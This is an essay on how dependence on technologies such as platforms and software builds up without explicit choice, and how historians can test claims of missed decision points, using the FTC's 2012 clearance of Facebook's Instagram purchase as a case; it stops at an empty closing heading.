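# Finding missed decision points in the gradual build-up of technological power

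## How technological power builds up without a single decision

Some technologies become infrastructure without any government or electorate deciding that they should. A product starts out as one option among several, people and organisations adopt it for their own reasons, and some years later they cannot easily work without it. Whoever controls the product has power over everyone who depends on it. Political scientists, historians of technology and regulators have studied parts of this process for decades, mostly under different names. Their work bears on when somebody could have stepped in and whether anyone noticed at the time.

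In July 2024, a faulty routine update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, grounded flights for days and hampered emergency services (*Infrastructure power*, Engelsberg Ideas). No parliament had voted to make air travel depend on one company's updates. The dependence built up because airlines, hospitals and banks each made a sensible decision to buy security software, and many of them chose CrowdStrike's.

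*The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research* (Hesmondhalgh, 2022) starts from the dictionary definition of infrastructure as the basic systems a country or organisation needs to run smoothly, such as transport, water and power. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star wrote in 1999 that infrastructure is invisible to the people it serves well and becomes visible only when it breaks down or shuts someone out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to the testing of AI systems. If Star is right, dependence on infrastructure can grow for years without any event that draws attention to it.

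### Infrastructural power

The term "infrastructural power" originally described states. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguished it from despotic power, which is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power but struggled to control anyone he couldn't see. A modern democracy cannot execute people at will, but it can tax almost everyone's income at source and store and retrieve large amounts of information about each of them.

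Mann also argued that the techniques behind this reach belong to no particular group. Writing developed in Mesopotamia as a tool of state and temple accountancy, but by the time of the alphabet, traders, village priests and small trading peoples had adopted it, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics similarly spread from states to large corporations. A company could therefore have infrastructural reach too, although Mann distinguished companies from states. In his example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit.

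In *Follow the Data! A Strategy for Tracing Infrastructural Power*, Flensburg and Lai (2023) extend the term "infrastructural power" to large technology companies, because these companies also shape what people and institutions can do by designing systems that others rely on. When Meta closed an interface that outside programs had used to draw data from Facebook, it disrupted many businesses and academic projects that had come to rely on it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, required phone makers to include its services in return for a licence to the Android operating system.

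In this wider sense, infrastructural power comes from controlling something many others need in order to act. Unlike the state power Mann described, which binds people by law inside a border, a platform's rules bind people because the alternative is to go without the platform, so its power lasts only as long as going without is painful. This kind of power existed before platforms. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, in Data & Society's *Databite No. 105*, compares platforms with the railroads and finance houses whose private power led American reformers to develop public utility regulation in the early twentieth century.

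Taking part in such a system gives a user little control over it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili for the exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

### How small choices add up

Dependence usually grows through a few mechanisms that economists have named, and an invented example shows how they connect. Suppose forty medical practices in one region need software to book appointments and send each other referrals. The first few use supplier A's program because it came installed on their computers. It is a *default*, the option a user gets without choosing, and many people keep a default because changing it takes effort and the benefit is uncertain.

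Once ten practices use A, the eleventh can join to send referrals to the other ten, a reason the first practice did not have. Economists call this a *network effect*, meaning that the product becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Among n users there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten practices make 45 pairs and forty make 780. Some pairs will never exchange a patient, so the formula exaggerates the value, but the value does grow as more practices join.

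Other firms now write billing tools and laboratory links that work with A. These are *complementary products*, which are worth more when people use them together. They attract more practices, which attract more tools. Meanwhile, every practice is filling A's database with its own records and training its receptionists on A's menus. All of this adds to the *switching cost*, the expense, time, data loss and retraining involved in moving to another supplier.

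Then supplier B appears with a better program, worth an extra €3,000 a year to each practice. Moving costs €5,000 once. A practice that moves alone also loses its links to the other thirty-nine, worth, say, €4,000 a year, so it would be €1,000 a year worse off even after paying to move. If all forty moved together, they would keep their links and each would recover its costs in under two years. But no practice can count on the others to move, so they all stay. This is *lock-in*, a state in which leaving a technology costs more than most users can bear, even if a better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur formalized a related argument in 1989.

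Each of the forty practices chose a booking system that was reasonable at the time, but none chose to depend on A. The process also produced a shared referral network, which is worth having. Still, there were real decisions along the way. Someone at A negotiated the pre-installation, and someone picked a data format that B could not read. A regional health authority could have asked for exportable records when only ten practices were involved. Google's search engine, Apple's App Store and Amazon's cloud business combine the same mechanisms in different proportions.

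Planners, like consumers, can produce lock-in. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises the "hedging circle" that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in energy supply. To be safe, officials forecast generous growth in demand and expand the existing system of large central power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then looks correct, and the next round of expansion looks cheaper than risking a shortage. Each power station is formally approved, but the growing dependence on one kind of supply results from the whole sequence.

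### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge is best known for a problem he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, somebody has to know about it while somebody can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this rarely happens. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, he argued, change has become expensive and slow.

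Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but roads, suburbs and jobs had grown up around the car. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*: technologies adjust to one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle: groups with an interest in keeping a technology in use gather around it and obstruct control.

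Collingridge's dilemma can leave room for missed chances to intervene. Taken literally, it would rule them out, because early on nobody could have known enough and later change would have been too difficult. But Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that it rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". Croy similarly objects that people gain knowledge gradually. In 1990 people could forecast the consequences of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, since they had eighty years of cars to learn from. Any opportunity to intervene lies in the period between early and late, when some people know enough and change is still feasible. How long that period lasts, and whether it exists at all,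 will differ from one technology to another.

Early ignorance can also have human causes. Genus and Stirling recount that in the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead came to set a wrong threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge treated this kind of expert dominance as an obstacle in its own right. Another obstacle he identified was competition between firms or states, which narrows the options people consider. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments competing for strategic advantage in AI distort their own rules and learn less from one another's, so policy itself makes the dilemma worse.

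### Collingridge's advice: keep decisions correctable

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer decisions they could correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and inexpensive to undo. He regarded preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred projects with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if the project turns out to be a mistake.

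He also described inflexible technologies as having long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. For the forty practices, the advice would favour short contracts and records that another program can read, even at a somewhat higher price.

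Croy objects to that higher price. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge himself admitted, and early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring for it either. The mistakes that eventually occur may be trivial, and a rigid project may reach an urgent goal sooner. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what will happen once it is in use.

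Both have a point. A buyer can see a ten-year contract or an unreadable data format on the day of signing, so ranking options by how easy they are to reverse takes little foresight, but deciding what that reversibility is worth takes a lot. Croy makes a more modest recommendation than Collingridge, that some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable. This is cheaper than making everything correctable and relies less on prediction.

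### Why the question may never come up

Collingridge wrote about people who face a decision and lack either knowledge or leverage, but sometimes nobody faces a decision at all. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised fellow political scientists who looked for power only in decision-making. They argued that people can also confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. They also discussed the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see them all enacted, but this doesn't show how much power the president has over Congress. By the same reasoning, a regulator who proposes only what an industry will accept leaves a record without conflict, however strong the industry is.

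Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the idea of non-decisions confuses covert control with a general bias in how a political system works, and that ordinary study of decisions could do the same job. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that in a fairly stable political system, power lies mainly with those who shape the norms and institutions behind the process. The reply defends the concept's importance but does not refute Debnam's distinction, which is useful for historical work. A *non-decision*, here meaning an issue that never reaches the point where someone must decide it, can occur because somebody blocked the issue or because nobody thought to raise it. A researcher would look for different evidence in each case.

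In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) offers a reason why nobody might question a growing dependence on a technology. In a passage on "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, he argues that people divide technology into making, which is a matter for engineers, and using, which seems occasional and harmless, like a telephone call. Neither category includes the way a technology rearranges the activity around it. Winner adds that people can notice a new pattern when they first meet it, as he did when a student explained that a term paper would be late because it had "crashed", but they stop noticing it once it becomes a habit. If this is right, the people best placed to notice a growing dependence are newcomers to it, who have the least evidence that it will last.

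Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, argued in his essay "Technological Momentum", in Johnson's collection *Technology and Society*, that young systems are relatively open to influence from society, while mature ones do more to shape it. Trained staff, specialised equipment, large organisations and sunk investment all help keep a system on its existing course. This momentum involves more than individual users' switching costs, because a change of course would also harm careers and institutions. Hughes thought a strong enough outside force could still redirect a mature system.

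### "No explicit choice" as a hypothesis

Powerful technologies don't always creep up on everyone, though these ideas may suggest that they do. People argued about the car, Collingridge's own example, while it spread, and some of them lost. A review on the website Resilience of a history of the car finds lock-in that is hard to undo, but also a striking amount of open conflict, with car companies shaping regulation in their favour.

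Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises recent scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI. He argues that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that reinforces the slide but none that would slow it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) goes further and attributes the pursuit of ever more general AI systems to choices by powerful people at a few companies.

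A company may deliberately make its product hard to leave while its customers sign contracts one at a time and no public authority considers the combined effect, so the public never chooses the resulting dependence. A claim that there was "no explicit choice" therefore has to specify who did not choose, and during what period. It can then be tested as a hypothesis. For example, a claim about government officials fails if a ministry's files show that they discussed the growing dependence, estimated the cost of an alternative and turned it down.

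## What counts as a missed decision point

A missed decision point is a period in which nobody took effective action even though four conditions held. At least one alternative was open, an identifiable actor had the authority and means to choose it, that actor had enough information to see a reason to do so, and the choice could plausibly have led to a different outcome. Saying that a government should have acted when a powerful company was still small does not show that these conditions held.

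### Critical junctures

The closest established idea is the critical juncture, from historical institutionalism, the branch of political science that studies how rules and organisations persist and change. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. During this period, the usual constraints loosen and powerful people have more options, but their choices start a process that later narrows everyone's options.

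They propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The "probability jump" is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up close to certain. "Temporal leverage" is how long the consequences lasted relative to the juncture itself. One way to combine them is

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

where P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, P₁ is its probability afterwards, T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose choices made over one year raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, ten years before the outcome. The score is about 0.76. If choices made over one month raise it from 0.9 to 0.95, four months before the outcome, the score is about 0.07. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody can assign exact probabilities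 to the past. The formula makes explicit what people already argue about, and shows why the last decision before an outcome is often not the one that mattered most.

A juncture is critical only for a particular outcome. An election can transform a country's party system without changing its central bank. A juncture is still critical if people seriously considered a change and rejected it. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that researchers who study only the cases that ended in change will misjudge which decisions mattered.

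Their definition of a critical juncture does not require anyone to have understood the stakes. One of their examples is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee that it would help turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution. The negotiators could easily have left the article out, so its inclusion was a critical juncture, but it was a decision point only if they could have worked out at the time what the article might do.

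### An alternative, an actor and enough information

The best evidence of a real alternative is a document from the time, such as a costed proposal, a draft rule or a motion that narrowly lost. The historian Niall Ferguson accepts only alternatives that contemporaries considered and wrote down. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, finds this too strict, because people do not record everything and some records disappear. The historian Paul Schroeder would also examine options that contemporaries failed to see. His approach suits this subject better, because Ferguson's rule excludes every chance missed through inattention, but it needs other evidence that the option was real. One example is a comparable authority taking the same step at about the same time. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that another country may have taken the option that the first did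 not, although a country that acts later may have learned from the first. A remedy first devised ten years later does not count as an alternative.

Alternatives can also disappear one at a time, so anyone who claims that "something could have been done" has to specify what. Capoccia and Kelemen use Henry Ashby Turner's history of January 1933, the month Hitler became chancellor, as a model study. Turner argues that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy, but that a military regime was still possible instead of a Nazi one.

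A claim that a decision point was missed also has to say who could have acted, and "society" and "the industry" cannot decide anything. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and each driver picks a side of the road, until small chance events, such as a dog running into traffic, tip everyone to the left or the right. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in much of Europe people in power made the choice. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across the continent. Someone may have the power to settle an outcome even when it seems to come from thousands of small choices.

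A statute, a contract or ownership can give an actor authority, but the actor also needs the means to use it. A regulator with the legal power to act but no staff to investigate does not meet this requirement, although the ministry that sets its budget might. The actor also needs some freedom to choose. Turner considered whether the dozen or so men who mattered in January 1933 were really following powerful interests behind the scenes. He concluded, largely from documents that had not been available before, that they were free to decide for themselves.

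The information test counts only evidence that the actor had or could have found before the decision. A report in the actor's files counts, as does a published fact that its staff could have looked up. Company emails that came out in court years later do not, and a retired official's memory of having had doubts is weak evidence, because people strongly tend to find an outcome foreseeable once they know it. How much information is enough depends on the action. To justify breaking up supplier A, the appointment-software company from the earlier example, a regional health authority would need good evidence that A's dominance would last and do harm. It could justify asking for exportable records just by knowing that practices were filling a database that no other program could read. Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions matters here because an actor can have enough information for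 a cheap, reversible measure years before it has enough for a drastic one.

### A path to a different outcome

The fourth test is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) was the first work to set out systematic rules for this kind of reasoning, and Levy later revised and extended them. The most important rule is to change as little history as possible. Imagining Al Gore as US president in 2003 requires changing a few ballots in Florida, whereas imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 requires changing so much else that nobody could tell which change had prevented the Cold War. For the forty medical practices, supposing that the authority's board voted the other way is a much smaller change than supposing that the region had always had a strong software industry.

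A small change at the start doesn't guarantee a different outcome. Levy cites Frank Harvey's study of a hypothetical Gore presidency, which concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too.

The assumptions also have to fit together. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that if America had had no railroads, other technologies would have taken their place, including the car. Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could have built railroads too.

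A counterfactual quickly becomes less plausible as it requires more steps. If a different outcome requires five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five happening is about 33 per cent. Levy therefore trusts short-range claims more than long-range ones. For example, "exportable records would have let ten practices leave within two years" is easier to defend than "exportable records would have produced a competitive software market".

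A different decision can also lead to much the same outcome. When people said that a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku had caused the escalation of the Vietnam War, the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy answered that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another soon comes along. If the health authority had kept supplier A out, supplier B might have locked in the same forty practices. Keeping A out would then have changed who held the power but left the practices just as dependent.

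Levy recommends testing each counterfactual against its strongest rival. This is needed in his own field, where scholars who emphasise chance and those who emphasise social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same war. A counterfactual that survives such a comparison is plausible but still unproven.

### Four ways to miss a decision point

Missed decision points differ in who noticed and what they did about it. Using the forty practices again:

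- Nobody noticed: A's public manual described a format that no other program could read, but nobody remarked on it until a practice tried to leave.
- Outsiders noticed, but nobody with authority did: a doctors' newsletter warned about the format, and no one at the health authority read it.
- The authority noticed and declined: its board received a costed proposal for exportable records and voted it down.
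- The authority acted too weakly: it required exportable records but accepted a stack of printed pages as an export.

One technology can go through all four over the years, so each label applies to a period in its history. The choice of label also depends on which records a researcher reads. If a junior official raised the problem and a manager kept it off the agenda, a researcher who reads only the board's minutes will probably conclude that nobody noticed. Evidence of this kind of blocked issue, which Bachrach and Baratz described, would be found only in the papers below board level.

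Under his minimal-rewrite rule, Levy accepts a neglected option as a small rewrite if it was overlooked by accident, for instance because information that normally reached a leader failed to arrive. The unread newsletter may qualify, provided the authority usually read such things. He does not accept an option that leaders passed over because they thought it too expensive, not worthwhile or politically damaging. Those are the usual reasons for declining, so many cases in which an authority knowingly turned down a measure would fail his rule, even though they look like the clearest misses.

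It helps to separate whether the board was responsible for its decision from whether it came close to deciding otherwise. The board had the authority, means and information, so people can fairly hold it responsible. A vote of five to four suggests that it came close to deciding otherwise. But if every member objected to the cost, a different decision would have required different members or a different budget, and a historian who claims that the outcome could easily have changed should say so.

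### Is there a point at all?

The strongest objection to looking for decision points is that institutions often change without one. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe several ways this happens. In "layering", people add new rules to old ones, which gradually changes how the institution works. In "drift", the rules stay the same while the world around them changes, so their effects change too. For example, Japan's governing Liberal Democrats held on to power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to their collection on rich democracies, complain that scholars tend to understate such change or dismiss it as minor adjustment.

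Technological dependence often builds up gradually. Supplier A adds referrals one year, billing the next and prescriptions after that, which resembles layering. Meanwhile, the health authority keeps purchasing rules written for paper records, which resembles drift. Capoccia and Kelemen concede that when causes build up steadily, an outcome becomes more likely each year, and there is no short period in which choices matter much more than usual. There may be a tipping point at the end, but they do not count it as a critical juncture.

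A decision point begins once all four conditions hold and ends when any one of them stops holding, so it needs no sudden event. Suppose A's manual appeared in 2011, a rival program went on sale in 2012, and the health authority gained control of software contracts in 2013. By 2018, moving everyone would have cost more than the authority could pay. The decision point lasted from 2013 to 2018, although nothing dramatic happened in either year and A's share grew smoothly throughout.

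Gradual change can also involve many decisions. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, define drift as a change in the effects of rules while people deliberately keep the rules the same. The US minimum wage loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law, so those who want it lower only need to block an increase. Mahoney and Thelen's main example is the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Labour had repeated opportunities to do so during the twentieth century but never did. Capoccia, in *When do institutions "bite"?*, argues that those who control the timing of reform can sometimes end an opportunity for it by delaying until the public loses interest.

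This reply doesn't always work. The four conditions may never hold together. If A's manual had appeared only in 2019, the information would have come after the means had gone, as Collingridge feared. A window can also be so long that identifying it explains little. Saying that Labour missed a decision point lasting most of a century adds almost nothing to saying that it never abolished the Lords. Capoccia and Kelemen accept a ten-year juncture for an outcome a century later, but they warn that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely old or new constraints are to limit people's choices.

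Inaction is also difficult to see, so claims of policy drift must meet a high bar for evidence, as Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) note in *Reassessing Policy Drift*. For example, purchasing rules might stay unchanged because officials refused to update them, or only because nobody reread them.

The reply is weakest where nobody had authority over the combined effect. If one body approved A's referral system, another its billing and a third its prescriptions, each could have refused its own part, but none could have prevented the overall dependence. A researcher should then conclude that the dependence as a whole had no decision point. There may still have been an earlier one, when a legislature divided up those powers and could have made one body responsible for their combined effect.

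## Reconstructing a past case from the record

People who know how a case ended tend to misread the evidence for whether the four conditions held, so it helps to work in a fixed order. A researcher first decides which outcome to explain, then lists the dated commitments that led to it and identifies who could have changed each one. The researcher then collects what those people could have known at the time, scores the forecasts they made, and works out the smallest different action they could have taken and its likely effect. Finally, a second person argues that nobody missed a decision point.

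Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 is a useful example because a long lawsuit has made many of the company's internal emails public. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, agreed to pay $1 billion for the photo-sharing app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, let the purchase go ahead. The FTC sued to undo the purchase in 2020 and lost at trial in November 2025.

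### Fixing the outcome

An outcome needs a measure, a set of rivals to compare against and an end date. "Facebook became too powerful" is too vague to explain, because it is unclear what evidence would count against it.

All three are debatable. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg compared apps mainly by the time people spend on them. The apps are free and most people use several, so counting users would count the same person many times. Time is also an imperfect measure, because watching a video takes longer than glancing at a photo. The choice of rivals made a larger difference. The FTC wanted to exclude both TikTok and YouTube. Meta had 54 per cent of the time Americans spent on such apps if only TikTok counted as a rival, and about 30 per cent if YouTube did too.

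When the FTC sued in December 2020, Facebook and Instagram had the same owner and did not compete as separate companies. Nobody disputes this modest outcome, so it is easier to work with than the larger claim that Meta held a monopoly, which needs separate evidence.

### Commitments, and who could have changed them

A commitment is a dated act that made the outcome harder to avoid, such as a contract or a vote. User growth doesn't count because nobody decides it. The dates below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), an earlier ruling in the same case, and from the FTC's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Meta Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Information on the British decision comes from King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012).

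| Date | Commitment | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, proposes buying Instagram | Zuckerberg |
| 8 April 2012 | Zuckerberg and Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom agree on $1 billion | Either of them |
| April to August 2012 | The FTC reviews the purchase | FTC staff and commissioners |
| August 2012 | Britain's Office of Fair Trading declines to refer the purchase for a deeper inquiry | The Office of Fair Trading |
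| 22 August 2012 | The FTC announces that it has closed its review | The five commissioners |
| Soon after the purchase | Facebook drops Facebook Camera, its own rival app | Zuckerberg |
| December 2020 | The FTC sues | The FTC, which could have sued earlier |

The right-hand column should list people who could have acted. Facebook's board is not listed because Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes and testified that he could not think of a time when the board had overruled him. The FTC belongs there, with a note that it would have needed a judge to stop the purchase if Facebook had resisted.

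### The as-of-date file

An *as-of-date file* contains only the facts and documents that a decision-maker had, or could have obtained, by a stated date. For the FTC's commissioners, that date is 22 August 2012. Each document needs two dates, the date it was written and the date the decision-maker could first have read it. Websites such as The Tech Emails Files help show when emails later became public, because the compilers label which came out through a congressional inquiry in 2020 and which at the 2025 trial.

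The FTC could easily have learned that Instagram was small and growing fast. It had 13 employees, no plan to make money and about 3.9 million monthly users in the United States, where Facebook had about forty times as many. Worldwide, it had grown from 25,000 registered users on its first day in 2010 to 35 million. Facebook was paying twice the value that investors had put on Instagram a few days earlier.

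The record is less clear on how hard the FTC looked. The agency took the rare step of asking the companies for additional information, and the review lasted over four months. But the FTC later said that it had limited the review at Facebook's request and relied on unsworn interviews and a few thousand documents. It also told the court that Facebook had relevant documents from before the purchase and had not provided them. Meta replied that it had met all its legal obligations (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The FTC said this while trying to win a lawsuit, so it had a reason to make its earlier review look thin.

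The emails that later became famous already existed. In February 2012, Zuckerberg told his finance chief he wanted to buy Instagram and perhaps other start-ups, partly to "neutralize a potential competitor" and partly to improve Facebook with their ideas. He added that Facebook would copy those ideas within one or two years anyway, and that "what we're really buying is time". He also worried that Facebook was so far behind on mobile photos that it might never catch up.

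These emails belong in the file because the FTC could probably have obtained them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), an FTC official stated that the commissioners had authorised compulsory process in the case, meaning legal orders to hand over evidence. The public record does not establish which emails the agency had already seen. The file excludes TikTok's American launch in 2018 and Instagram's $16.5 billion of revenue in the first half of 2022, a figure from Bloomberg Law's *Meta Withheld Information on Instagram, WhatsApp Deals, FTC Says* (2024).

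### What the sources can show

A published dissent proves that someone raised an objection with the people deciding, and when. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that nobody had doubts. The FTC (2012) announced a 5–0 vote and gave no reasons. All five commissioners may have been confident, or several may have had doubts but no case they thought they could win.

Internal staff memos can reveal those doubts. In 2012, FTC lawyers and economists wrote memos recommending that the commissioners close the Instagram review. Meta later asked to see them, but Boasberg refused, and the agency's rules let it protect such papers for 25 years, until about 2037, so historians know what the staff recommended but not why. Leaked memos can fill such gaps, but whoever leaks them may choose which parts to release. Parts can also be missing by accident, as when the *Wall Street Journal* first obtained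 only alternate pages of an FTC staff report on Google. Staff also write memos as advice, and may overstate one side so that senior officials can test it.

Trial exhibits are genuine documents, but lawyers have selected them from a very large number to help one side. For example, the FTC's opening slides quoted talking points for a call with investors in May 2012, during the review. The talking points described Facebook's network effects as substantial and its users' investment in the site as hard to leave behind. A researcher would want to know whether anyone read them out on the call, and what the same executives told investors about competition at other times.

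Court dockets, the running lists of filings in a case, show who argued what and when, but the documents in them can be misread. Judge Boasberg's 2024 ruling vividly recounts the Instagram emails, although he was only deciding whether the FTC had enough evidence to go to trial. It would be wrong to quote that account as his finding about why Facebook bought Instagram.

An archived web page can show that a statement was public by the day an archive copied it, but not that an official read it. A gap in the archive doesn't mean the page wasn't online.

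Memoirs and later testimony are the least reliable guide to what somebody knew, partly because the speaker often has something to defend. At a congressional hearing in 2020, Zuckerberg said that Instagram's success looked obvious in hindsight but had been "far from obvious" at the time, according to International Business Times' *Mark Zuckerberg Antitrust Hearing* (2020). That claim served his interests, but it may be true. He also said he thought the FTC "had all these documents", according to a news report that a blog reposted as *Facebook Bought Instagram to Neutralize* (2020). The FTC's later filing contradicts him on that.

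### Why knowing the outcome distorts the reading

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the event ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated, from the account alone, how likely each outcome had been.

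People who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while people who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21 per cent among people who did not know the ending and 38 per cent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. The accounts were otherwise identical, so the difference came from the ending. This tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it is called *hindsight bias*. It persisted in a second experiment, in which Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome.

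The effect has held up well. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a smaller average effect of about 0.4.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a situation much closer to a missed decision point, in which a city could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who judged the choice in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should pay, while 57 per cent of those who learned that it hadn't paid and a flood had followed judged it negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no noticeable difference.

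Warning people about hindsight bias or urging them to try harder generally does little to reduce it. Having them explain how things could have gone differently works better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced the bias by asking neuropsychologists to give a reason for each possible diagnosis in a case, including the ones that had turned out wrong. But asking for many alternatives can backfire. In a study by Sanna and colleagues (2002), people who had to list ten ways an event could have ended differently found it hard, and then saw the actual ending as more inevitable than people who had to list only two.

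For a historical case, this suggests asking for one or two alternative endings, with evidence for each. Giving the file to readers who don't know the ending is better still. Readers would recognize Instagram, so a researcher could remove the names and mix its file with files on similar start-ups from 2012. Path, a small social network, would be a good choice because Zuckerberg named it in the same emails. It had only about two million users in April 2012 and closed in 2018. If readers can't tell the two files apart, the FTC's commissioners probably couldn't have either.

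### Scoring the forecasts

Comparing old forecasts with what happened shows whether the people who gave warnings had foresight. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Zuckerberg wrote in his emails that Instagram and Path could be "very disruptive to us" if they grew large, but he didn't put a number on either forecast. Suppose he gave each of them a 40 per cent chance of growing large within five years. If Instagram counts as a success and Path as a failure, his Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.26. Including Path makes his warning look ordinary, though it seems prophetic when judged on Instagram alone.

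Even this is too generous. Instagram grew with Facebook's money and engineers, so its later size does not show how large it would have become alone. Any forecast about a company that is later acquired has this problem, and a careful researcher will mark the forecast as impossible to score.

The $1 billion price was also a forecast backed by money, but it combined what Instagram might earn with what it was worth to Facebook to keep Instagram from competing. The value of the deal also changed for unrelated reasons. Facebook was paying partly in shares, and The Next Web (2012) calculated that by August a fall in their price had cut the total to about $747 million.

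### The smallest different action

The FTC could have taken a smaller step than blocking the purchase by keeping the review open and demanding the executives' emails about why they wanted Instagram. It had the authority, and this would have required some staff time and a few months' delay. It needed very little information to justify asking, since the largest social network was paying double the recent valuation for a fast-growing app that people used to share photos with friends.

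Its likely effect is harder to establish. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the FTC would have found the important emails, a 50 per cent chance that the commissioners would then have sued, a 40 per cent chance that a judge would then have stopped the purchase, and a 50 per cent chance that an independent Instagram would then have become a serious rival. With these invented numbers, the chance of all four happening is only 8 per cent. It is safer to claim only that the commissioners could have decided with better evidence.

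The FTC could still challenge the purchase after clearing it. The agency wrote in its closing letters that the decision should not be taken as a finding that no violation had occurred, and Boasberg later rejected Meta's argument that the 2012 clearance made the purchase presumptively legal. But the FTC did not bring a challenge for eight years. By then Facebook had owned Instagram for most of the app's existence, and the market around them was changing.

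### Arguing that nobody missed anything

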